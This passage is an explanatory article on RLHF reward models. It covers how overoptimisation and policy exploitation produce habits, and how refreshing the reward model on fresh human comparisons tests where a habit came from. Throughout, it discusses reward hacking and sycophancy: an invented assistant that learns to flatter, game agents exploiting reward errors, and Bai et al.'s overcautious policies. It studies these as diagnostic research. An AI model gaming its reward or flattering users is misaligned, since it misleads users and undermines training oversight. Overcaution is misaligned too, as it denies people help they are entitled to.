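# Refreshing a reward model on current policy samples to test whether exploitation caused a trait

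## How preference training works and what a reward model refresh is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. It is one stage in turning a text predictor into a chatbot, and developers use it for goals that no one can write down as a rule, such as tone or helpfulness. Much of the manner that users notice in a model comes from RLHF, as do some habits that no developer wanted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists stock phrases, hedging, over-apologising and flattery among the common signs of too much RLHF.

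How to fix a habit of this kind depends on its cause. The people who judged the model's answers may have liked it, or they may not have, and something went wrong between their judgements and the finished model. An obvious test is to collect new judgements on the model's current answers, train again with them, and see whether the habit fades. Interpreting the result correctly takes some knowledge of how the training works.

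### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already hold a conversation, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on example exchanges. This starting model is called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever picks the next action; for a language model, it is the probability the model assigns to each possible response to a prompt.

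The reference policy writes two responses to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). The choices are still noisy. In an early experiment for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) picked the best of four short texts themselves and agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

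Thousands of such choices go into training a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a new output layer that returns a single number. That number should be higher for responses that raters would prefer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. For two responses A and B with scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

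$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

which is the logistic function of the score difference. Take an assistant that sometimes opens its answers with unsolicited praise ("What a thoughtful question!"). Suppose the reward model scores a certain answer at 1.5 with the praise and 0.7 without it. The difference is 0.8, and the formula predicts that raters will choose the praising version 69% of the time. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing, so a score means something only next to another score for the same prompt.

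Training adjusts the reward model to assign as high a probability as possible to the choices raters made. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. Here the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose the praising answer and 1.17 if the rater chose the plain one, because the model assigned the plain answer a lower probability.

In the last stage the policy writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference policy:

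$$\text{training reward} = r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference policy to give a particular praising answer, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, well below the 0.8 that the praise adds to the score. Some developers barely penalise drift. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the weight to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

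### Why the scores become unreliable

According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty is there partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. That range is limited because the reward model learned from the reference policy's responses. As training goes on, the policy produces text that the reference policy rarely produced, and the reward model scores it by extrapolation.

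Collecting more comparisons of the old kind does not fix this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model generally cannot match human judgement everywhere, and that fitting one tends to leave errors where training responses are rare. The best reward model for the reference policy's responses is therefore not, in general, the best one for the current policy's responses, even with unlimited data. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of comparisons among very good responses. Policy training pushes responses toward those high scores.

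Further training can lead to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a language model as a counsellor for 200 steps against a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward model's score kept climbing, but the policy's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies opening with the word "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a second run, on creative writing, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The benchmarks only estimate quality, but it is hard to believe that readers wanted that word in almost every story.

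Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. According to Lambert, an overoptimised policy has learned to raise the score on new prompts too, but the score is not quite the right measure.

Bai and colleagues showed the problem without collecting new human judgements. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained policies against the first reward model only. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model scored the policies lower than the first did. Both were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably came from quirks of the first model. The gap may understate the problem, because two reward models trained so similarly can share errors.

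### Three sources of a trait

A trait here is a measurable tendency of the policy across many prompts. For example, an assistant might open 5% of its answers with praise before RLHF and 40% afterwards.

Raters may have preferred the opening, choosing an answer that has it over the same answer without it. In that case, the reward model has learned their preference correctly, and policy training has produced what they preferred. A developer may still regret the result. Lambert notes that preference data can give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate, and recalls the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model affirmed a user who reported feeling like a god.

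Another possibility is reward model misgeneralisation, where the reward model scores praise too highly. Raters may not care about opening praise, or may mildly dislike it, but in the pairs they judged, the answers with praise also happened to be more thorough. The reward model learned to give higher scores for praise, even though raters preferred those answers for their thoroughness. This error exists as soon as reward model training ends, so anyone could find it before policy training starts by scoring the same answers with and without the opening praise.

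The remaining possibility is policy exploitation, in which training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Training may amplify a small error that the reward model had from the start, turning an occasional compliment into a habit. It may also lead the policy to write kinds of responses that raters never judged. For example, the reference policy may never have written a whole paragraph of admiration, so the reward model scores such a paragraph highly only because raters liked a single friendly clause.

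Misgeneralisation and exploitation overlap. Exploitation requires an error in the reward model, but a reward model can contain errors that policy training never reaches. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "objective compression", the loss that occurs when complicated human aims are reduced to a single score, and "optimization amplification", the search pressure that drives a policy to where the score misleads. Rater endorsement can also contribute. Raters might like the friendly clause but tire of the paragraph, in which case the 40% has no single cause.

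### What a refresh is

In a reward model refresh, developers sample responses from the current policy, have human raters compare them, and retrain the reward model with the new comparisons. They then train the policy against the new reward model. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019, training their reward model once before policy training and 19 more times during it. Bai and colleagues mixed the new comparisons with the old and trained new reward models and policies in each round. Casper and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fresh labels are the usual remedy when a reward model no longer scores the policy's responses accurately. They add that overoptimisation is hard even to detect without labelled examples of the kinds of responses the policy now produces.

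Iterated RLHF alternates between refreshing the reward model and training the policy. It is called online RLHF when the rounds are frequent or continuous, though the terms are used loosely. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) treats them as synonyms, and Bai and colleagues called their method "iterated online RLHF" while acknowledging that this use of "online" was unconventional. Asghari, Chute and colleagues ran both versions in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). In the periodic version, each round lasted 400 batches of 64 comparisons, or 25,600 comparisons, after which they retrained the reward model and the policy from their initial states on all the comparisons so far. In the online version, they adjusted both models slightly after every batch of 64.

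That difference matters for tracing a trait because a policy that continues training can keep an old habit of praising, while one that restarts from the reference policy has to learn it again. The raters in that experiment were simulated by a much larger reward model, called a gold reward model. This is common in this research because it lets the experimenter know the "true" preference exactly.

Refreshes are also routine outside research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers update the preference data, evaluation prompts, safety policies and reward models. This makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to just one of those updates.

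### Retraining without new human judgements

Collecting human comparisons is slow and expensive, so several methods update the reward model without new ones. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons to suit the current policy. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the policy's current responses, on the grounds that human annotators often can't keep up with repeated labelling.

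Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, go further and generate the preferences automatically. One of their two methods samples several responses to each prompt and groups those that mean the same. The preferred response is the one with the highest reward score in the largest group, and the rejected response comes from outside that group. The method improved their models. With the praising assistant, however, if two responses in the largest group differ only in the opening compliment, and the existing reward model overrates compliments, the one with the compliment becomes the preferred example. The old error would then pass into the new data with no rater to correct it.

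Baldo and colleagues tried the opposite bias. They built about 15,000 new pairs from training responses and added them to roughly 30,000 original ones. In each new pair, the preferred response had a high score from the old reward model and none of the unwanted habits on a list written by a language model, while the rejected response had at least one of those habits. The policy they trained on the new reward model overoptimised again, mostly with different habits. If praise had been on the list and then disappeared, that would have shown that the new pairs worked against praise, but not whether people like it.

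For that reason, only retraining with new human comparisons counts as a refresh here. The other methods may produce a better reward model, but they cannot measure what raters think of the policy's current outputs, which the diagnosis depends on. Ziegler's and Bai's teams did use new human comparisons, but they ran their refreshes to get better models, not to find the cause of a trait.

If raters really liked the praise, they would prefer it again in the new comparisons, the new reward model would reward it again, and the new policy would keep praising. Suppose instead that after the refresh, praise drops from 40% of answers back towards 5%. The question is whether this drop shows that exploitation caused the trait.

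## What each explanation of a trait predicts after a refresh

A drop in praise can count for or against an explanation only if that explanation predicts how far praise should drop. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) provides most of the mathematics for such predictions. The paper studies sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief, but its main result covers any trait that a response either has or lacks.

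### From a reward gap to a habit

Let $b = 1/\lambda$ be the optimisation strength, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the drift penalty, so that a lighter penalty means a larger $b$. If training found the best possible policy for the penalised reward, that policy would be

$$\pi_b(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{b\,r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained policy gives the same responses as the reference policy, but in different proportions. A response's probability grows or shrinks with its score, and $b$ sets how sharply.

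Now let $g$ be 1 if a response opens with praise and 0 if it does not. Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues gives the change in the rate of praise on a prompt:

$$\text{rate after} - \text{rate before} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\left(g,\; e^{b\,r}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

The covariance is taken over the reference policy's responses. Praise becomes more common exactly when the reference policy's praising responses have a larger average weight $e^{br}$ than its plain ones, so in principle a developer could predict the habit before policy training starts by sampling from the reference policy and scoring the samples.

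For a yes-or-no trait the result becomes simpler. Let $p$ be the reference policy's rate of praise, $p'$ the rate after training, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ the average weights of praising and plain responses. Then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Suppose that praising responses have the same spread of scores as plain ones, only shifted up by a constant gap. Then $m_1 = e^{b \times \text{gap}}\, m_0$, and taking logarithms gives

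$$\text{log-odds after} = \text{log-odds before} + b \times \text{gap}$$

Real scores may not follow this pattern, because $e^{br}$ grows so fast that a few very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose every praising answer scores 0.5, while 95% of plain answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3. The praising answers have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.15. With $b = 0.5$, praise becomes slightly more common, as the averages suggest. With $b = 4$, it almost disappears, because the few plain answers that score 3 get almost all the weight. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind, and their guarantee for average scores covers only weak optimisation.

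### From raters' choices to the gap

The most likely source of the gap is the raters. A reward model can learn how to score responses with the trait relative to those without it only from mixed pairs, in which one response has the trait and the other does not. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a "mixed-pair bias statistic", which is the log-odds that a rater chooses the response with the trait, averaged over the mixed pairs that the reference policy would produce.

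Their Theorem 4 states that this average is positive exactly when the reward gap is positive, and the proof shows that the two numbers are equal. The theorem assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the reward model has unlimited data and can represent any scores. If raters choose the praising response with 60% probability in each mixed pair, the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$.

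No set of raters follows the formula perfectly. They may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no scores can reproduce. Theorem 5 limits the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average difference, over mixed pairs, between the true share of choices for the praising response and the share that the reward model predicts. If all these shares lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{gap} \;\geq\; \text{mixed-pair statistic} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

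With shares between 10% and 90% and an average error of three percentage points, the gap can be at most 0.33 below the raters' preference. A preference of 0.405 would still guarantee a positive gap, though a small one.

The 60% example assumes that raters choose praise equally often on every prompt, and the prediction depends on that assumption. If raters choose praise 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 30% on the other half, the overall rate is still 60%. With $b = 4$ and a reference rate of 10%, however, a policy would praise almost always on the first half and almost never on the second, for a total of about 50%, compared with 36% in the uniform case. Predictions should therefore be made separately for each prompt, or at least for each kind of prompt.

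Ordinary mixed pairs also differ in more than the trait. If the answers with praise are also more thorough, even a perfectly accurate reward model will show a positive gap. Testing whether raters endorse the praise itself requires pairs that differ only in the praise.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined both kinds of pair. In 2,500 comparisons from a public training set, raters chose the answer with list formatting in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had it. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. The researchers also had a language model rewrite answers to add one trait, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions carried the marks of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per trait. Four reward models trained on the public data disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of the list pairs, but on more than half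 of the jargon pairs.

The raters seemed to favour lists more strongly in the edited pairs than in the training data, and jargon less strongly. Lists therefore look like a rater-endorsed trait, at least for these raters. Jargon looks more like misgeneralisation, because some of its modest success in the training data probably came from other qualities of the answers that used it.

### The praise example in numbers

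Suppose an assistant's reference policy opens 10% of its answers with praise, $b = 4$, and the old reward model always scores an answer 0.55 higher for opening with praise. The log-odds of 10% are −2.20, and training adds $4 \times 0.55 = 2.20$, bringing them to 0, so the trained policy opens about 50% of its answers with praise.

Developers now run a refresh in which the new reward model learns the raters' preference exactly, and they train again from the reference policy with the same $b$. The new rate depends only on how often the fresh raters choose praise, assuming that they do so equally across pairs:

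| Fresh raters choose praise in | New gap | Rate of praise after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 63.4% of mixed pairs | 0.55 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 36% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 5% |

If raters are indifferent to praise, the rate should return to exactly the reference rate. If it falls below that, raters dislike praise. If it is 36%, raters' preference for praise accounts for the rise from 10% to 36%, and the old reward model's excess accounts for the remaining 14 points.

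That last reading assumes that the original raters had the same preferences as the fresh ones. If the original raters instead chose praise in 63.4% of mixed pairs, their log-odds were 0.55, which equals the old gap. In that case the old reward model represented their preferences accurately, so it contained no error for training to exploit, and the whole fall from 50% to 36% came from rater drift. A developer who looked only at the rate of praise would wrongly attribute the fall to exploitation.

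Very little drift in the raters' choices can produce this mistake. Their choices moved by 3.4 percentage points, and optimisation amplified that into a 14-point fall in the policy's behaviour. Anyone using the test therefore needs to measure separately whether the raters have changed.

### How far to trust the formula

Shapira and colleagues tested the link between gap and behaviour mostly on questions with known answers. Some prompts included a user's guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. They sampled 128 responses to each prompt, 64 with a standing instruction to support the user's view and 64 with one to put accuracy first. They scored the responses with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

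The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The next test used best-of-N selection, which samples N responses from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This applies optimisation pressure without training. As N grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. The same model also agreed with users more often after RLHF than before it.

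This is good evidence that the sign of the gap predicts the direction of change, but weaker evidence about where the gap comes from, because no human raters judged these responses. A positive gap could reflect a real human preference or a reward model's mistake. Shapira and colleagues favour the first explanation and describe sycophancy as a feature of the preference distribution. But the theory that links the gap to raters assumes an ideal reward model, which almost rules out misgeneralisation from the start. They also acknowledge that the two sets of responses were written under different instructions and may have differed in style. The reward models may have given higher scores to an encouraging or assertive tone, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment.

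The formula's other large assumption is that training reaches the exact optimum. Bai and colleagues' penalty weight of 0.001 makes $b$ equal to 1,000, so the formula predicts that a gap of 0.01 would move praise from 10% of answers to more than 99.9%. Real training stops well short of that, so it is more sensible to estimate $b$ from a finished run, by dividing the change in log-odds by the gap, than to read it off the training settings. Shapira and colleagues also note that limited data and overoptimisation could alter the effects they predict. The exact percentages in the example are therefore illustrative, but the direction of each effect is more dependable.

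### Why a fade does not separate misgeneralisation from exploitation

If the raters have not changed, the three sources of a trait lead to different observations:

| Source of the trait | Old reward model on the reference policy's responses | Old reward model on the current policy's responses | Trait after the refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters endorse it | Matches raters | Matches raters | Stays |
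| Reward model misgeneralisation | Overrates the trait | Overrates it by a similar amount | Falls to the rate that raters' preference supports |
| Policy exploitation of responses that were rare before training | Matches raters on most samples | Overrates the trait, increasingly as training goes on | Falls to the rate that raters' preference supports |

The last column explains why a fade counts against stable rater endorsement, but it has the same entry for misgeneralisation and exploitation.

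Two invented runs show how different the causes can be. In both, $b$ is 4, the reference policy praises in 10% of its answers, and raters do not care about praise. In the first run, the reward model scores every praising answer 0.55 too high, and praise rises to 50% of answers.

In the second run, the reward model scores ordinary praise correctly, but one in a thousand of the reference policy's praising answers contains a whole paragraph of admiration, and the reward model scores those 2 points too high. Training multiplies those answers' odds against any other answer by $e^{8}$, or about 3,000. Praise rises to 31% of answers, and three quarters of the praising answers contain such a paragraph. After a refresh with accurate new scores, praise goes back to 10% of answers in both policies.

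The two runs differ in the old reward model's errors. In the first, it overrates praise by 0.55 on both the reference policy's answers and the trained policy's. In the second, it overrates praise by an average of 0.002 on the reference policy's answers and 1.5 on the trained policy's. A check of 64 praising answers from the reference policy would have had a 6% chance of including any of the paragraphs.

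Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give this comparison a formal basis. They prove that

$$\left|\text{average error on policy samples}\right| \;\leq\; C \times \sqrt{\text{average squared error on training samples}}$$

where the training samples are the responses from which the reward model learned. The factor $C$ is 1 if the policy has not moved and grows as it gives more weight to responses that were rare in that data. In the first invented run $C$ is about 1.7, so an error on the policy's answers must already have been visible, at a similar size, on the reference policy's. In the second run $C$ is about 23, which leaves room for a nearly invisible error to become a large one.

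Tang and colleagues also split $C$ into a part for changed prompts and a part for the changed policy. Here, both sets of responses should answer the same prompts, so that only the policy differs.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes a similar contrast in its definition of reward hacking. The training reward must correlate with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and optimising it must leave the policy with less true reward than the base policy had. In the paper's RLHF experiment, where a gold reward model supplied the true reward, the two rewards correlated on the base policy's responses. After training without a drift penalty, the correlation broke down and the median true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. The requirement that the policy end up worse overall is too strict for tracing a single trait, because a policy can acquire one bad trait through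 exploitation while improving in other ways.

Ideally, developers would track the error throughout training. In simulations it usually grows as the policy moves further from its starting point, according to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025).

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a case where this did not happen. The researchers trained a small model on questions with an answer key and checked the reward against the key on all 25,600 responses. The reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so on average it did not overrate the policy's responses. Matters of taste such as praise have no answer key, so fresh human comparisons have to take its place.

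Many reward model errors never influence the policy, so counting errors is not enough. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) analysed which outputs gain probability during training. It found that an error generally does little harm if the output's score, even with the error, is below the policy's average at the start. Errors on outputs that are very rare at the start also have a negligible effect, for a given length of training.

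This second finding seems to conflict with the invented paragraph of admiration, which went from one answer in 10,000 to nearly a quarter of answers. The formula describes the policy that unlimited training would produce, while Shang and colleagues describe how the policy changes during training, in a simplified setting with a single prompt. A real policy might take a very long time to start producing the paragraph often, or it might do so sooner because making ordinary compliments more likely also makes longer ones more likely. In either case, the errors that matter most for attribution are high scores on responses that the policy actually gives.

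The two causes overlap, so one could fairly say that the policy in the first invented run exploited a misgeneralised reward model. Comparing the sample sets shows whether the reward model already made the error on ordinary responses before policy training, or whether the error became important only because training led the policy to produce unusual responses. Better original comparisons would have prevented the first run's habit, while correcting the second run's calls for comparisons on responses that hardly existed when the original raters did their work.

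### What fresh labels show before retraining

Before training a new reward model, the developers can use the new comparisons to check whether the old one overrates praise. They score the same pairs with the old model and use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into predicted choices. If the model predicts that raters will choose praise in 63.4% of mixed pairs and they choose it in 45%, it overrates praise by the current raters' standards. To learn when the error arose, the same raters should also judge mixed pairs from the reference policy. If the developers used the original labels for those pairs instead, a change in the raters could look like a difference between the two policies.

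Detecting small errors takes many labels. Distinguishing 60% from 63.4% at two standard errors takes about 800 independent mixed pairs, even though that gap corresponds to a 14-point difference in the policy's behaviour.

A reward model can also favour a trait about as often as people do while disagreeing with them on many individual pairs. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred sycophantic answers about as often as people did, yet disagreed with the human majority on roughly 40% of the pairs. A developer should therefore compare the model's choices with people's on each pair.

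*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a training method built around such a comparison. The method pairs behaviour from the current policy with behaviour from a reference policy, collects preferences, and sorts the pairs into those the original reward ranked correctly and those it ranked wrongly. It leaves the reward unchanged where the ranking was correct and mainly lowers it for behaviour that the original reward had overrated. It worked well with simulated preferences on control problems such as traffic management. No one has shown the same for a language model's habits, but the sorting step applies there directly.

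A disagreement between the reward model and human preferences still does not show that the trait caused it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) sensibly treats a pattern as a possible bias only if the reward model disagrees with a clear human preference and editing the response confirms that the pattern affects the score. For praise, the editing step means checking that adding a compliment and removing it move the score in opposite directions.

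### What retraining adds

Fresh labels can show that the old scores overrate praise, but not that those scores caused the policy to praise, because the habit may have come from another stage of training. Testing the cause requires an intervention, such as replacing the reward model and training again. If the habit fades when only the reward has changed, the old reward was sustaining it. Retraining also shows whether the policy can lose the habit at all and whether another replaces it.

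But the reward has to be the only thing that changes between the two runs. Suppose the second run in the praise example is shorter, so that $b$ is effectively 3 instead of 4, and the new reward model has the same gap of 0.55 as the old one. Praise falls to 37%, close to the 36% in the table, although neither the raters nor the reward model has changed.

An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues suggests how large such side effects can be. Like a refresh, their reweighting method replaces the reward model partway through training. It also changes the drift penalty to keep the policy close to its most recent version instead of the original reference policy. In a summarisation task, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons against reference summaries, according to a gold reward model. Changing only the penalty, while keeping the old reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached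 68.6% after one replacement of the reward model and 71.7% after two. These figures come from single runs, but most of the improvement apparently came from changing the penalty.

In the praise example, the same change would reverse the result. If the penalty is measured from the current policy, a new gap of 0.405 raises the share of answers with praise from 50% to 84%, even though raters like praise less than the old reward model implied.

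## What earlier reward model refreshes changed

The calculations so far assume that fresh comparisons correct the reward model's errors. Researchers have tested that assumption since 2017, first on agents playing video games and later on language models. They mostly studied whether refreshing produced a better agent, so their results give only indirect evidence about what caused a single trait.

### Game-playing agents with old and fresh comparisons

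In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the score. A rater watched pairs of clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, and the agent trained on the reward model's predictions. The rating and both kinds of training ran at the same time, so the rater kept judging the agent's current behavior and the reward model was never far out of date.

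To test whether the timing mattered, the team also ran a version in which all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. In both versions, a simulated rater made the choices, always preferring the clip with more real reward. With minor exceptions, both versions also used the same number of comparisons, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

Agents that trained on early comparisons alone did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

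Christiano and colleagues' explanation is that the agent's behaviour moved away from the early clips, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. The agent acts at random at first, and a random Pong player presumably loses many points and wins few, so the early clips would have shown a lot about losing and very little about scoring.

The cause of the endless rally is almost known. The simulated rater followed the real score, so it would always have preferred a winning shot to another exchange. But the reward model probably gave too little credit for scoring, not too much for rallying. Similarly, a language model might keep opening with praise because the reward model underrates some better kind of opening that the policy hardly ever writes. Comparing answers that praise with ordinary plain ones would not reveal this.

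Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) looked for exploitation more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents first imitated a human player in nine Atari games and then trained on a reward model. On the schedule with the most comparisons, the rater, again usually simulated, made 500 before this training and 6,300 during it.

The team then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. This should have been easier, because the reward model had already learned from an entire successful run. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept changing, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score plummeted, although the published curves show only one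 run for each.

The original agent had done well with the same reward model. The reward model's remaining errors probably concerned behaviour that the original agent never tried, and the new agent encountered them by taking a different path. Liu, Shi and Sun argue more generally that a reward model can fit its preference data well and still offer no guarantee once a policy optimises it.

In the attribution test, a refresh therefore corrects the reward model mainly for the policy that supplied the responses. If developers then retrain from the reference policy, praise may disappear and another exploited habit may take its place. The disappearance would still be informative about praise, but it would not show that the new reward model is free of errors.

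Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. When comparisons kept arriving, the real score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but these drops were temporary. In their account, once an exploit makes up a significant part of the agent's behaviour, a rater can mark it as bad. The attribution test looks for this kind of fade, although Ibarz and colleagues tracked scores and didn't count particular behaviours.

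In some experiments, human raters tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. These choices created "reward pits" that trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Fresh comparisons did not prevent this, because the raters' choices caused the problem.

### Weekly refreshes of an assistant

Bai and colleagues applied the method to a general-purpose assistant. Over about five weeks, they updated the deployed policies roughly once a week and collected 22,000 new comparisons, all about helpfulness. They expected policies trained for high scores to produce the very good responses that the earlier comparisons lacked.

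The team worried that RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, which would leave raters with less to choose between, so they deployed several policies at once, from different rounds and different points in training. Variety matters even more when testing for one trait, because a policy that includes praise in every answer never produces a pair in which only one answer contains it.

The final reward model scored the new responses higher, but they were also harder to tell apart. The model predicted raters' choices in 74% of held-out pairs written mostly by the starting model, 70% of those from best-of-N selection (usually with N at 16), and 67% of those from the refreshed policies.

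Raters clearly preferred the refreshed policies to policies trained without the new comparisons, but the refreshed policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai's team therefore ran a controlled comparison with two new policies. They trained one policy's reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses, and the other's on the same total number, with roughly 15,000 each from the starting model, best-of-N selection and the refreshed policies. All other settings were identical. Raters again clearly preferred the policy with the mixed data.

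This is good evidence that comparisons of highly optimised responses are more useful than the same number of comparisons of the starting model's responses. It is weaker evidence for refreshing itself, because only a third of the mixed data came from RLHF policies and best-of-N selection may account for part of the gain.

The two policies also saw different prompts, because each trained partly on the prompts from its own comparison data. The pool of raters changed over the project too. Bai and colleagues thought that its quality had probably improved, and they note that this might complicate judging the refreshes. They add that experienced raters, whom they discouraged from repeating themselves, may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations.

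The reward models were still inaccurate after the refreshes. The policies improved during training, but raters' preferences between them did not match the reward models' predictions. The team attributed a significant part of the mismatch to the shift in the policies' responses.

The paper does describe the decline of one trait, but a refresh didn't cause it. At an earlier stage, many policies gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues came to believe that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. In the harmlessness data, raters had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model could learn what to avoid but not what a thoughtful answer to a delicate question looks like.

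The team partly fixed the habit by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during policy training. If they had refreshed the reward model at the same time, they could easily have mistakenly attributed the decline to the refresh.

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained agents to build towers in a simulated playhouse, following spoken-style instructions about details such as which objects to use. Human raters watched recordings and marked the moments when the agent made progress or went wrong, rather than comparing pairs.

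The team collected 55,000 episodes from an agent that had only imitated people, trained a reward model on the marks those episodes received, and used it to train a better agent. They then collected 66,000 episodes from the better agent, trained a new reward model on both sets, and used it to train another agent from the original weights. This third agent was the best of the three and did better than humans on the test. But its reward model had learned from more than twice as many episodes as the first one, so the improvement could have come from fresh data or from more data.

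### A formula for repeated rounds

Human comparisons are too expensive for tracing overoptimisation in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. Finally, they trained policies against these smaller models and recorded the gold reward during training.

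Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where the starting policy's reward counts as zero and the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. A larger $\alpha$ means more true improvement for each unit of distance. A larger $\beta$ means that this improvement wears off sooner. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, after which further training does harm.

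Gao and colleagues did not run repeated refreshes, but they worked out what the curve implies for them. Suppose a policy covers the total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps and gets a new reward model before each one. Every step then adds $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \log(d/k))$ to the gold reward, and the $k$ steps together give

$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Refreshing the reward model each round gives a gain of $\beta d \log k$ over using one reward model throughout. The gain grows in proportion to the distance $d$ but only logarithmically with the number of rounds $k$.

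As an illustration, take $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.15$, with natural logarithms. With a single reward model, the gold reward peaks at 1.55 when $d$ is about 10.3. If training continues to $d = 20$, the results are:

| Rounds | Distance per round | Final gold reward | Gain over one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.09 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 4.31 | 3.30 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.17 | 4.16 |
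| 8 | 2.5 | 7.25 | 6.24 |

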